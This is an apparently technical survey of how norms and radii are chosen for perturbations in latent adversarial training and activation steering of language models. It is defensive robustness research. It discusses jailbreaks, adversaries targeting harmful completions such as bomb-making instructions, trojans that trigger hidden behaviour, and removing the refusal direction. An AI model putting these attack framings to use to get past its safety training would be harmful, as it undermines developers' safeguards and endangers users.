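# Choosing the norm for perturbation budgets in latent adversarial training and activation steering

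## Perturbation budgets in latent adversarial training and steering

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and activation steering both change a neural network's behaviour by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In LAT, an optimisation procedure called the adversary perturbs these activations during training in whatever way most degrades the model's answers, and the model learns to answer well despite the perturbation. After training, a user can steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, for example to make it more truthful or less likely to refuse.

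Latent adversarial training and activation steering both need a perturbation budget, which limits how much they can change a model's activations. The budget consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius ε, which is the largest size allowed. The usual norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared components. Whitened norms measure a change relative to how much the activations normally vary, and output-sensitivity norms measure it by its effect on the model's predictions. The choice of norm matters because activation vectors have thousands of components, and a change that is tiny under one norm may be enormous under another.

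### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, the activation, written h. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers pass information along a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the update for token t at layer l as

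hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aₜ⁽ˡ⁾ + mₜ⁽ˡ⁾

where a comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and m from a small network that processes each token separately. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 8 reaches every later layer.

Representation engineering means controlling a model through its activations, without changing its weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "activation engineering" as a synonym. The approach relies on the observation that many concepts, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to directions in activation space. It usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and takes little compute to apply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of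 models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list steering as one of that research's safety uses, along with knowledge editing and monitoring.

A steering vector v is a direction of this kind. The common recipe, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out, takes two collections of prompts, one that expresses the target concept and one that does not, averages the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other. Methods differ mainly in how much data they use and where they intervene. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds it at every position during generation. In each case the update is

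h → h + αv

with a coefficient α that the user chooses. The same v can have different effects in different contexts, since, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the result depends on the activation it lands on and on what the remaining layers compute.

### Norms, balls and three tools

A norm gives every vector a length. Only the zero vector has length zero, doubling a vector doubles its length, and the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality). The Euclidean norm, or L2, gives the vector (3, 4) a length of 5. The L1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 7, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value and gives 4. All vectors of length ε or less form a ball of radius ε. The Euclidean ball is round, but the ball of a whitened norm is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where activations vary more.

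Comparing the norms takes three further tools:

- The covariance matrix Σ records how the components of an activation vary, alone and together. If one component has a standard deviation of 10, another of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, Σ has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The whitened length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) of a perturbation δ then counts standard deviations: a change of 1 has length 0.1 in the first component and 10 in the second.
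- The Jacobian J collects the rates at which each output of a function changes with each input, so that a small change δ moves the output by about Jδ. For the function that sends (a, b) to (3a, a + b), a change of (0.1, 0) moves the output by (0.3, 0.1).
- The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all outcomes, in units called nats. From a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.51 nats; to one that lands heads 60% of the time, 0.02. Applied to a language model, p is the next-token prediction before a perturbation and q the prediction after it.

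### The objective of latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network in two at the layer under attack. The first part, f, turns an input x into an activation, and the second part, g, turns the activation into an output. With y for the desired answer, θ for the weights, and L for a loss that is large when the output is wrong, the objective for one training example is

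min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

and training sums this over all examples. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. The adversary looks for the perturbation within the ball that makes the loss as large as possible, and training then adjusts the weights to make that worst loss as small as possible. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ goes onto the input. For language models the difference has practical weight, because text comes in discrete tokens and no gradient can nudge a word slightly, whereas activations are continuous.

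An adversary of this sort is untargeted: it drives the model away from the right answer and any wrong one will do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version for cases where developers know what the model must not do. Their adversary lowers the loss on a particular harmful completion ỹ,

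min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

while training still rewards the harmless answer y under the resulting perturbation. For a request for bomb-making instructions, y is a refusal and ỹ is the instructions. The two goals also combine. In the recipe of *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the adversary maximises the loss on y minus the loss on ỹ, which pushes the model away from refusing and towards complying at once. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the versions against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), untargeted LAT did about as well under some attacks and much worse under others.

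The inner problem has no exact solution for a real network, so practitioners approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random vector, and run the model.
2. Compute the gradient of the adversary's objective with respect to δ, working back from the output to the perturbed layer.
3. Move δ a short step in the direction that helps the adversary.
4. Measure δ. If it has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside. For a Euclidean ball this means multiplying by ε/‖δ‖: with ε = 2, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (1.2, 1.6).
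5. Repeat from step 2, often 8 or 16 times in all, then hold δ fixed and update the weights.

The fourth step uses the norm. The radius is only an upper limit on the size of δ. If the updates to δ are small and few, δ stops well inside the ball and the effective budget is smaller than the stated one. More updates take more computation, and He and colleagues estimate that eight of them account for about two-thirds of LAT's total.

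Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε. They choose the radius by trying several values. Recent recipes use Euclidean radii as different as 2.0 and 6.0, on different models and tasks.

### Steering as a perturbation of fixed size

In the same notation, steering sets δ = αv. The Euclidean size of the change, |α|·‖v‖, corresponds to ε and depends on both the coefficient and the length of the vector. For example, a vector of length 8 with α = 0.5 produces as large a change as a vector of length 1 with α = 4. Even with unit vectors, equal coefficients are hard to compare between models whose activations differ in length. *Steerable by Design* (2026) therefore reports α divided by the median length of the activations at the steering layer, which is a relative norm.

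Steering differs from LAT in how it uses the budget. The LAT adversary searches the whole ball and may find a new direction for every example, while a steering vector keeps one direction and always uses its full length. Since v is given in advance, changing the norm only changes the scale on which α is measured, whereas in LAT it also changes which perturbations the adversary finds. Steering and LAT also differ in the number of tokens involved. A steering vector of length 2 added at 100 positions has a total Euclidean length of 20 when the whole sequence is treated as one vector. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per token or per sequence.

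### Where the idea of a budget came from

By 2018, computer vision researchers were training networks against hidden-layer perturbations, mostly to resist small changes to images. In AI safety, the idea grew out of Paul Christiano's worry about failures that no tester can trigger. His example was a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptographic challenge. An adversary that searches over inputs will miss this failure because it would have to factor the number first.

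Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, explains Christiano's remedy, which lets the adversary describe a dangerous situation without constructing it. Christiano set two conditions for these descriptions, or "pseudo-inputs". A model must still be able to behave acceptably on all of them easily enough, and the adversary must be able to easily find one on which the model fails, if one exists. Hubinger added that a yes-or-no rule for admitting descriptions might be the wrong constraint, because situations likely to arise in deployment matter more, and proposed weighting situations by their probability.

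*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes training a model, the "Agent", to be robust to an adversary, the "Surgeon", that edits its internal state. With the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon doesn't need to factor anything, because it can look for the internal switch that triggers the bad behaviour and flip it. But an unrestricted Surgeon can always make the Agent fail, for example by pushing the last layer towards the word "kill" to make the model say it. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit, so that +5 is allowed but +10⁹ is not.

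One commenter under *Latent Adversarial Training* objected that a cap on each activation could forbid the edit that would reveal the failure. The switch might be a single activation that is normally small and becomes very large when the factors appear, and reaching it through many small upstream edits might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed a "modification budget" that the Surgeon could use for a few large edits or many small ones. The budget would be a fixed L1 norm, or L2 as a variant, perhaps with edits to later layers counting more. With a budget of 10, either norm allows one activation to move by 10, but if the edit is spread evenly over 100 activations, L1 allows 0.1 each and L2 allows 1. A reply suggested deriving the limit from the network's weights, using the largest factor by which its layers can amplify a signal.

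### Three jobs for one budget

A budget can keep the perturbed activation plausible, meaning close to activations that the model produces on real text. To this end, Casper and colleagues constrained the norm and also clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch. They did not want complete plausibility, because they think that visiting internal states no input can produce is what lets LAT reach failures that testers have missed.

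The budget can also set the strength of the adversary. The model learns little if the radius is too small, and no model could answer correctly if it is too large. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on the trained model fell steadily as the Euclidean radius grew, with clearly diminishing returns beyond a radius of 1. Comparisons between layers also need a common scale. Casper and colleagues set the limit to a fixed proportion of the activation norm when they compared layers.

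The remaining job is to limit side effects, such as lost capability or incoherent text. In LAT, other parts of the training help with this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, adds a loss term on unperturbed harmless prompts and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Plain steering has no training loop to repair side effects, so limiting them depends more on the choice of δ. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reverses the usual problem by fixing how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction, then finding the activation that meets this requirement with the least change along other meaningful directions.

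A single norm may not be a good measure of plausibility, attack strength and side effects all at once. Suppose two uncorrelated components of an activation each have a standard deviation of 10, and the first barely affects the model's prediction while the second affects it strongly. A change of 5 in either component is half a standard deviation, so both changes have the same whitened norm and count as equally plausible, although the second is a much stronger attack. An output-sensitivity norm distinguishes them, but it would also allow a huge change in the first component, far outside anything the model computes on real text, because the estimated effect of that change is close to zero. Euclidean length does not distinguish the components. Side effects are even harder to measure, because steering is supposed to change the output and the KL divergence alone cannot separate the change the user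 wanted from the rest.

### What the latent adversary stands for

Which job should come first in LAT depends on what the adversary represents. In work on images, a budget may describe what an attacker could plausibly do, such as altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Casper and colleagues reject that reading for activations. They explicitly exclude attackers with access to the latent space, and observe that for such attackers, latent attacks would amount to a form of fine-tuning. Their adversary represents failures that developers cannot foresee, including jailbreaks, trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), new kinds of attack and rare events. *Steerable by Design* does test an attacker who edits activations, by subtracting a concept's direction from the residual stream, but this is a separate problem.

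An attacker's powers therefore don't determine the norm or the radius. The right norm for LAT is the one whose training transfers best to real failures, and the plausibility of the perturbations matters only to the extent that it improves this transfer. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal ask more generally when training against one threat model protects against a stronger, unknown one.

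Such transfer can fail. Casper and colleagues tested image classifiers on 18 kinds of attack held out of training and found that most classifiers trained against norm-limited changes to the image became less robust to these attacks. In text generation, some configurations of LAT entrenched trojans. The same team tried normalising the budget by the spread of activations, saw no clear difference, and concluded that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

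## What a Euclidean budget assumes, and whether equal lengths have equal effects

A Euclidean budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, limits the length of a perturbation, regardless of its direction or the activation it is added to. Researchers who use this budget as a proxy for something else, such as the effect on the output or the distance from natural activations, assume that equal lengths correspond to equal amounts of that quantity in every direction and at every activation.

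One formula covers the Euclidean norm and its two rivals:

size of δ = √(δᵀMδ)

M is the identity matrix for Euclidean length and Σ⁻¹ for the whitened norm. If M has the wrong overall scale, the ball keeps its proportions but is too large or too small. This is a problem of units, so changing the radius fixes it. Changing the radius can't fix wrong proportions in M, which make the ball extend too far in some directions and not far enough in others.

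A Euclidean ball is a sensible default for an untrained transformer. Guda (2026) notes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that the residual stream has no preferred directions before training, and that training creates them. The experiments below measure how much a trained model's response varies with direction.

### The same radius in different models

The lengths of real activations illustrate the units problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the mean activation length at the layer they steered in each of three models. Their steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The last column of the table below shows how large a perturbation of length 6 would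 be relative to the mean activation length in each model. Recent LAT recipes use a range of radii that includes 6.

| Model | Layer | Mean activation length | Range of steering coefficients | Length 6 as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 20 | 1577 | ±1000 | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 772 | ±400 | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 35 | ±10 | 17% |

Relative to activation length, the same radius is about 45 times larger in the Llama model than in the Qwen model. Readers therefore can't tell much about an adversary's strength from ε = 6 unless the paper also reports the activation lengths.

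Activation lengths also vary within a model. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) reports that they grow with depth, and *Angular Steering* (2025) cites this kind of variation as the reason additive steering needs careful tuning at each layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compares lengths for different texts at the same layer. They were fairly uniform at middle and later layers in Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers in Gemma.

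Even an average at the right layer can mislead, because it depends on which tokens it covers. The figure of 1577 for Qwen covers the prompt tokens, including the fixed tokens of the chat format. The mean over the tokens that the model generates is only about 840. A steering vector of length 1000 is therefore 63% of the activation's length by the prompt average and 119% by the average for generated text. Added at right angles, the vector would make an activation of length 1577 about 1.18 times as long and one of length 840 about 1.56 times as long. The second factor is close to the 1.57 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured.

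### What a relative norm repairs

A relative norm limits the perturbation to a fixed fraction of each activation's length, ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖h‖. With ρ = 0.1, the radius is 84 for a typical generated token in Qwen and 3.5 for an average token in Llama. Multiplying every activation in a model by 10 would multiply the radius by 10. Choosing ε by trial at each layer, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, also corrects for the average length at that layer, but not for differences in length between tokens.

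The relative norm sets M in the formula above to the identity matrix divided by ‖h‖². The ball's radius is then proportional to ‖h‖, but it is still the same in every direction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether matching the geometry in this way also matches the effects. In Qwen, they compared three perturbations:

- subtracting a single SAE feature associated with philosophy of mind, with a coefficient of 1000
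- subtracting three features at once, with a coefficient of 500 each, for a combined length of about 955
- moving 1000 units in a random direction, repeated for 50 directions

Subtracting the three features and applying a random perturbation each made activations between 1.50 and 1.58 times as long on average and left them at the same angle to the original (cosine 0.64), but the outputs differed. When asked for a recipe, the model usually still wrote a recognisable one after a random perturbation. With the three features subtracted, it sometimes wrote the outline of a recipe and filled it with meaningless codes. A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 completions with three features subtracted, 1 of 90 with one feature subtracted, and 6 of 2,400 under random perturbations. In Gemma, adding three features together produced degenerate text, such as endless repetition, in 58.3% of answers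 to ordinary requests, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length.

These figures come from six prompts, and two of those prompts produced six of the seven flagged completions in Qwen. The random perturbations also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary, to 0.65 of its normal level. The single feature reduced it to the same level, and the three features together reduced it to 0.56. Five other sets of three features, matched in length, never produced the codes but led to more degenerate text than the original set. Perturbations of equal length clearly had different effects here, but which one was worst depends on the kind of damage being measured.

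The timing of the damage can also differ. Guda removed the direction that corresponds to the token the model is about to predict, then sorted the remaining directions of the residual stream by how much activations vary along them. Disrupting the directions with the most variation changed the text immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it only several tokens later. A KL divergence that covers only the next token would miss much of this delayed effect.

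### Steps along the activation itself

A step along the activation's own direction should have unusually little effect, because most current language models normalise the activation before it enters each block. In the common form, RMSNorm, the model divides the activation by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √D, where D is the number of components. Before a learned rescaling of each component, the result always has length √D and keeps only the direction of the original.

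*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of this operation:

J = (√D / ‖h‖) · (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

The expression in brackets removes the radial part of a perturbation, which is the part parallel to h. The factor in front scales the rest by 1/‖h‖. A small perturbation therefore affects the next block through its component perpendicular to h, divided by ‖h‖, which is a good argument for a relative norm.

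The vector h = (3, 4) has length 5, and RMS normalisation maps it to (0.85, 1.13). Adding (0.3, 0.4), a radial step of length 0.5, gives (3.3, 4.4), which normalises to the same vector. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), a perpendicular step of the same length, gives (2.6, 4.3), which normalises to (0.73, 1.21).

*Angular Steering* concludes from this that direction is what matters and that steering should rotate activations while keeping their length. The argument is sound for the input to the next block. But each block normalises only its own input and adds its output to the original activation, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. If a radial step makes h longer, the block's output stays the same and becomes a smaller part of the sum. Suppose h has length 20 and the block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum points 26.6° away from h. If a radial step of 2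 first lengthens h to 22, the sum points only 24.4° away. The block after that therefore receives a different direction, although the difference of about 2° is smaller than the 5.7° that a sideways step of 2 would cause immediately. A radial step has exactly no effect only after the last block, because nothing more is added before the final normalisation.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the components. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that this removes one fixed direction whatever the input. RMSNorm has no such direction. Adding the same number to every component leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged. The residual stream carries the added number forward, but every later LayerNorm subtracts it again, so a step of any size in this direction leaves the prediction unchanged. It follows from the algebra that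 steps of equal length do not all have equal effects in these models.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of radial steps and rotations of equal Euclidean length. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a LayerNorm model whose activations have lengths of about 15 to 25 at the layers they tested. At every token and at each of eight middle layers, they either rescaled the activation or rotated it in a random direction. The table shows how much each change raised the model's prediction loss from a baseline of 4.107.

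| Length of step | Loss increase, radial | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Small rotations did far more damage than small radial steps, and the gap narrowed as the steps grew. On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, radial steps of length 5 lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotations of the same length lowered it by only 1.6. This reversal is hard to explain by normalisation alone, and Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm. The ratio of 42.9 should therefore not be used as a general conversion factor between the two kinds of step.

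Other experiments also found that direction carries most of the information but length has some influence. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as toxicity from the activations of seven models. The classifiers did about as well after normalisation as before it, and little better than chance when they had only the length. In steering, however, when the researchers turned activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer gave more fluent text than keeping the original length, reducing perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), replacing an activation with a rescaled substitute reduced accuracy only when the substitute was scaled down to a quarter of its normal length.

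### Sparse-autoencoder errors and the choice of baseline

The radial direction is one of hundreds or thousands. A series of experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 768 components per activation, tested other directions. The experiments began with a puzzle about sparse autoencoders.

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation x lies at some distance ε from x, which SAE training tries to reduce. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Wes Gurnee, 2024) tests whether this distance is a good guide to the damage. Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions and compared the KL divergence of the next-token prediction with the KL after moving x the same distance in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions raised the KL by 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random steps, depending on the layer. Changing only the length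 of x to that of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the cause had to be direction.

Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in unusually harmful directions, but he first listed a simpler explanation, that the random steps might have been unusually harmless. Suppose activations have 1,000 components but vary only within a 500-dimensional subspace, and directions outside it have little effect on the model's output. About half of an isotropic step's squared length then lies outside the subspace. If KL grows with the square of the length, the step has about half the effect of an equally long step within the subspace.

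*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) provides evidence for this explanation. Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the last token of ten-token texts at an early layer in several kinds of direction, including isotropic directions and directions towards random points drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These covariance-matched points differ from each other mostly in the directions in which real activations differ. If one component has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, the difference between two matched points has on average 99.99% of its squared length in the first component, while an isotropic step divides its squared length evenly between the two. The model was much less sensitive to the isotropic directions, and Heimersheim and Mendel judged them a poor baseline.

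They also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a covariance-matched point. This suggested that the model responds specially to real features, beyond what covariance captures. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found that comparing such steps with steps along SAE features is unfair. A step from x towards any target is in the direction of the target minus x, so it partly erases x, while a step along an SAE feature does not.

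Their improved baseline takes two covariance-matched points, neither of them the starting activation, and uses the difference between them as the direction. A second version uses the difference between two real activations. Lee and Heimersheim applied these directions at every token position in layer 6, over about 2 million tokens and at lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. They found that:

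- steps that subtract the starting activation changed the output more than steps that do not
- covariance-matched differences changed it much more than isotropic steps of equal length
- differences between real activations changed it about as much as covariance-matched differences

Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier result about moving towards real activations, because the subtraction may explain most of it.

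When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the SAE test with the new baselines, the apparent pathology largely disappeared. In layer 6, reconstructions and covariance-matched steps of the same length had nearly the same KL. In other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes more harmful than the baseline and sometimes less, and Lee leaves the reason open in a longer write-up (2024). SAE errors do more damage than isotropic noise of equal length, as Gurnee measured, but his conclusion that the errors were abnormal did not hold up because it relied on an isotropic baseline, which implicitly treats all directions as equivalent.

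The more important finding for perturbation budgets is that two baselines, both using random rather than adversarial directions, had clearly different effects at the same Euclidean length. The evidence is limited to averages in one small model, GPT-2, and Lee and Heimersheim say that the pattern was less clear in individual cases. Still, it shows that GPT-2 responds more, on average, to perturbations in the directions in which its activations naturally vary. This is a problem for whitened norms, which count a step in those directions as short and so allow it to be longer.

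### Activation plateaus

All of these comparisons concern whether M has the right proportions. But a model's response may not follow any formula of the form √(δᵀMδ), because it can stay almost flat as δ grows and then rise sharply.

Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus around real activations in GPT-2. When they rotated a real activation towards a covariance-matched point, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, but it rose immediately when they started from a covariance-matched point. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. Real activations had the most pronounced plateaus, and activations assembled from SAE features had weaker ones, even when the features had realistic frequencies and angles to each other. So the effect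 of a step depends on where it starts, and the mean and covariance of the activations are not enough to tell which starting points have plateaus.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mapped the space between pairs of real activations in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the first prompt's activation with a series of blends of the two prompts' activations and measured how far the final activation moved. For dissimilar prompts, the final activation stayed near the first prompt's, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear in a small Qwen2 model. The jump was sharper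 in larger models and after more training, and it was absent in untrained models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families but not in Gemma, although later work did measure plateaus, where the output barely changes, in Gemma-2-9B.

The plateaus seem to come from the MLP blocks, the small networks that process each token separately. In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP blocks' output fixed along the whole path between two prompts removes the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention blocks makes little difference. LayerNorm is not essential either. A version of GPT-2 without it has almost the same plateaus, though that version started from a model trained with LayerNorm.

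The plateaus also become flatter, and their edges steeper, as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement increases. The Jacobians of the MLP blocks may explain this. They are small near each of the two real activations and large somewhere in between. The effects of successive layers roughly multiply, so a modest difference in each layer is enough to produce a sharp step. If each of ten layers shrank a difference to 0.8 of its size near a real activation, about 11% would remain. If each enlarged it by a factor of 1.3 near the boundary, it would grow almost 14-fold.

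### Feature-specific error correction

One theory predicts both the plateaus and an unusual shape for their edges. Researchers commonly think that language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature creates small false signals along others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress many small false signals while still responding to a real change in one feature.

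Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models of between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a candidate feature, keeping the length constant, and noted the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. The candidates were mostly steering vectors for concepts such as gender or wealth. The researchers then repeated the rotation for mixtures of two candidates. If x and y are the parts of a step along the two directions, and x₀ and y₀ are the distances at which each direction alone crosses the threshold, they fitted the boundary as

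(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, the only shape a norm of the form √(δᵀMδ) can produce. When p is above 2, the boundary bulges outwards between the two directions, so a mixture of them has to go further to reach it than either direction alone.

Steering vectors had a median p of 2.30 and a mean of 2.42. SAE features and directions found by searching for large effects also had means above 2, at 2.28 and 2.21. Three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired activations, had means between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for steering vectors held in all six models, at several layers, and when KL divergence replaced distance as the measure of change. Because each axis is measured against its own threshold, p does not measure how sensitive the model is to each direction. That sensitivity also varied between directions, by a factor of up to about 70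 when measured by KL.

For two directions, an exponent of 2.3 is a small departure from an ellipse. If both directions have the same threshold, an equal mixture must be about 5% longer than either direction alone to reach it. If the same rule held for an equal mixture of 100 directions, which the experiment did not test, it would have to be 35% longer. The true exponent may also be higher. In a toy model with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents between 3 and 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were only roughly aligned with the features.

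Besides error correction, the plateaus could reflect a more general robustness that models learn in training, or a tendency to pull activations back to a curved surface on which natural activations lie. Whatever the cause, the models respond more to certain directions than to mixtures of them, and an ellipsoid cannot fully describe this pattern. An ellipsoid has at most as many independent axes as the activation has components, which is too few to single out every feature if superposition is right.

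### From tiny steps to finite ones

Plateaus matter most for norms that rely on the model's response to very small changes. Near an activation h, the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the step's length, at a rate that depends on direction. An output-sensitivity norm estimates these rates from derivatives at h and applies them to the whole ball. If a step of length 1 causes a KL of 0.0001 nats, the square rule predicts 0.16 nats at length 40. But if the plateau ends at length 30, the true KL at length 40 could be 2 nats or more, and the derivatives at h would not show this.

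Using the square rule to extrapolate from small steps can overestimate or underestimate the damage, even in the same model and at the same layers. In the measurements by Vardhan and Teja, the rule would predict 25 times as much damage at length 5 as at length 1. For rotations, this gives a loss increase of 9.2, more than twice the actual 3.757, because the damage levels off as predictions approach randomness. For radial steps, it gives about 0.2, roughly a third of the actual 0.700.

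Rotations of length 1 already raised the loss noticeably in that experiment, with no sign of a plateau. This is probably because Vardhan and Teja changed every token at eight layers, whereas most plateau experiments change one token at one layer. LAT is closer to Vardhan and Teja's setup, since it perturbs all prompt tokens, often at several layers. However, Lee and Heimersheim still saw an initial plateau when they perturbed every token at a single layer.

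Steering depends on finite steps even more directly, because a vector that stays within the plateau barely changes the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an early activation of Gemma-2-9B by 30° towards a poverty direction, which moves it by about half its length, and the model produced text about poverty. At that distance, a norm fitted to tiny steps may rank two steering vectors in the wrong order. The only reliable check is to run the model with perturbations of the size that will be used.

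## How the norm determines which perturbation is chosen

A LAT adversary looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within its budget. Someone steering a model looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given change in behaviour. The solution to both problems depends on the norm, and for small perturbations the same formula applies to both.

### One formula for attack and steering

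Let g be the gradient of an objective with respect to the current activation. In LAT, the objective might be the model's loss on the right answer. In steering, it can be the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activations. A small perturbation δ changes the objective by about gᵀδ, which we call its gain. As before, the size of δ is √(δᵀMδ), and M must give every nonzero perturbation a positive size.

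The adversary wants the largest gain with δᵀMδ ≤ ε²:

1. The best δ lies on the edge of the ball, because a longer step in the same direction gains more.
2. At the best point, no small move along the edge can raise the gain, so g is perpendicular to the edge there. The perpendicular at δ is Mδ, so Mδ is a multiple of g, and δ = cM⁻¹g for some number c.
3. Putting this into the budget gives c²gᵀM⁻¹g = ε², which fixes c.

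The strongest perturbation and its gain are therefore

δ = εM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g), gain = ε√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

For steering, fix the gain at ρ and look for the shortest δ. The geometry is the same, so δ is again cM⁻¹g, but now the condition gᵀδ = ρ fixes c:

δ = ρM⁻¹g / (gᵀM⁻¹g), length = ρ / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Both perturbations point along M⁻¹g and only their lengths differ. This result is standard in optimisation. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states it for updates to a network's weights, and *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, apply it to steering. The two problems are also linked in practice. Yu, Do and colleagues showed that removing the single direction that carries refusal approximates the worst-case perturbation of a language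 model's safety.

Each norm gives its own direction:

- With M = I, the Euclidean norm, δ points along g.
- With M = Σ⁻¹, the whitened norm, δ points along Σg and leans towards components that vary widely on real text.
- With M = G, the output-sensitivity norm, δ points along G⁻¹g and leans towards components that barely affect the prediction.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output-sensitivity length is a Mahalanobis length with G⁻¹ as the covariance. In practice, some directions have almost no effect on the output, or none, which makes G⁻¹ enormous or nonexistent. Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, so their budget also depends partly on Euclidean length.

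The usual steering vector is a difference between two average activations and is not computed from this formula. Wang and colleagues class it as Euclidean, though they concede that any direction with some effect on the concept fits M⁻¹g for a suitable M and g. An idealised textbook case suggests classing it as whitened instead. Suppose that activations with and without a concept follow two normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by v. The best linear probe then has a gradient proportional to Σ⁻¹v, so the whitened perturbation points along ΣΣ⁻¹v = v, the difference of means.

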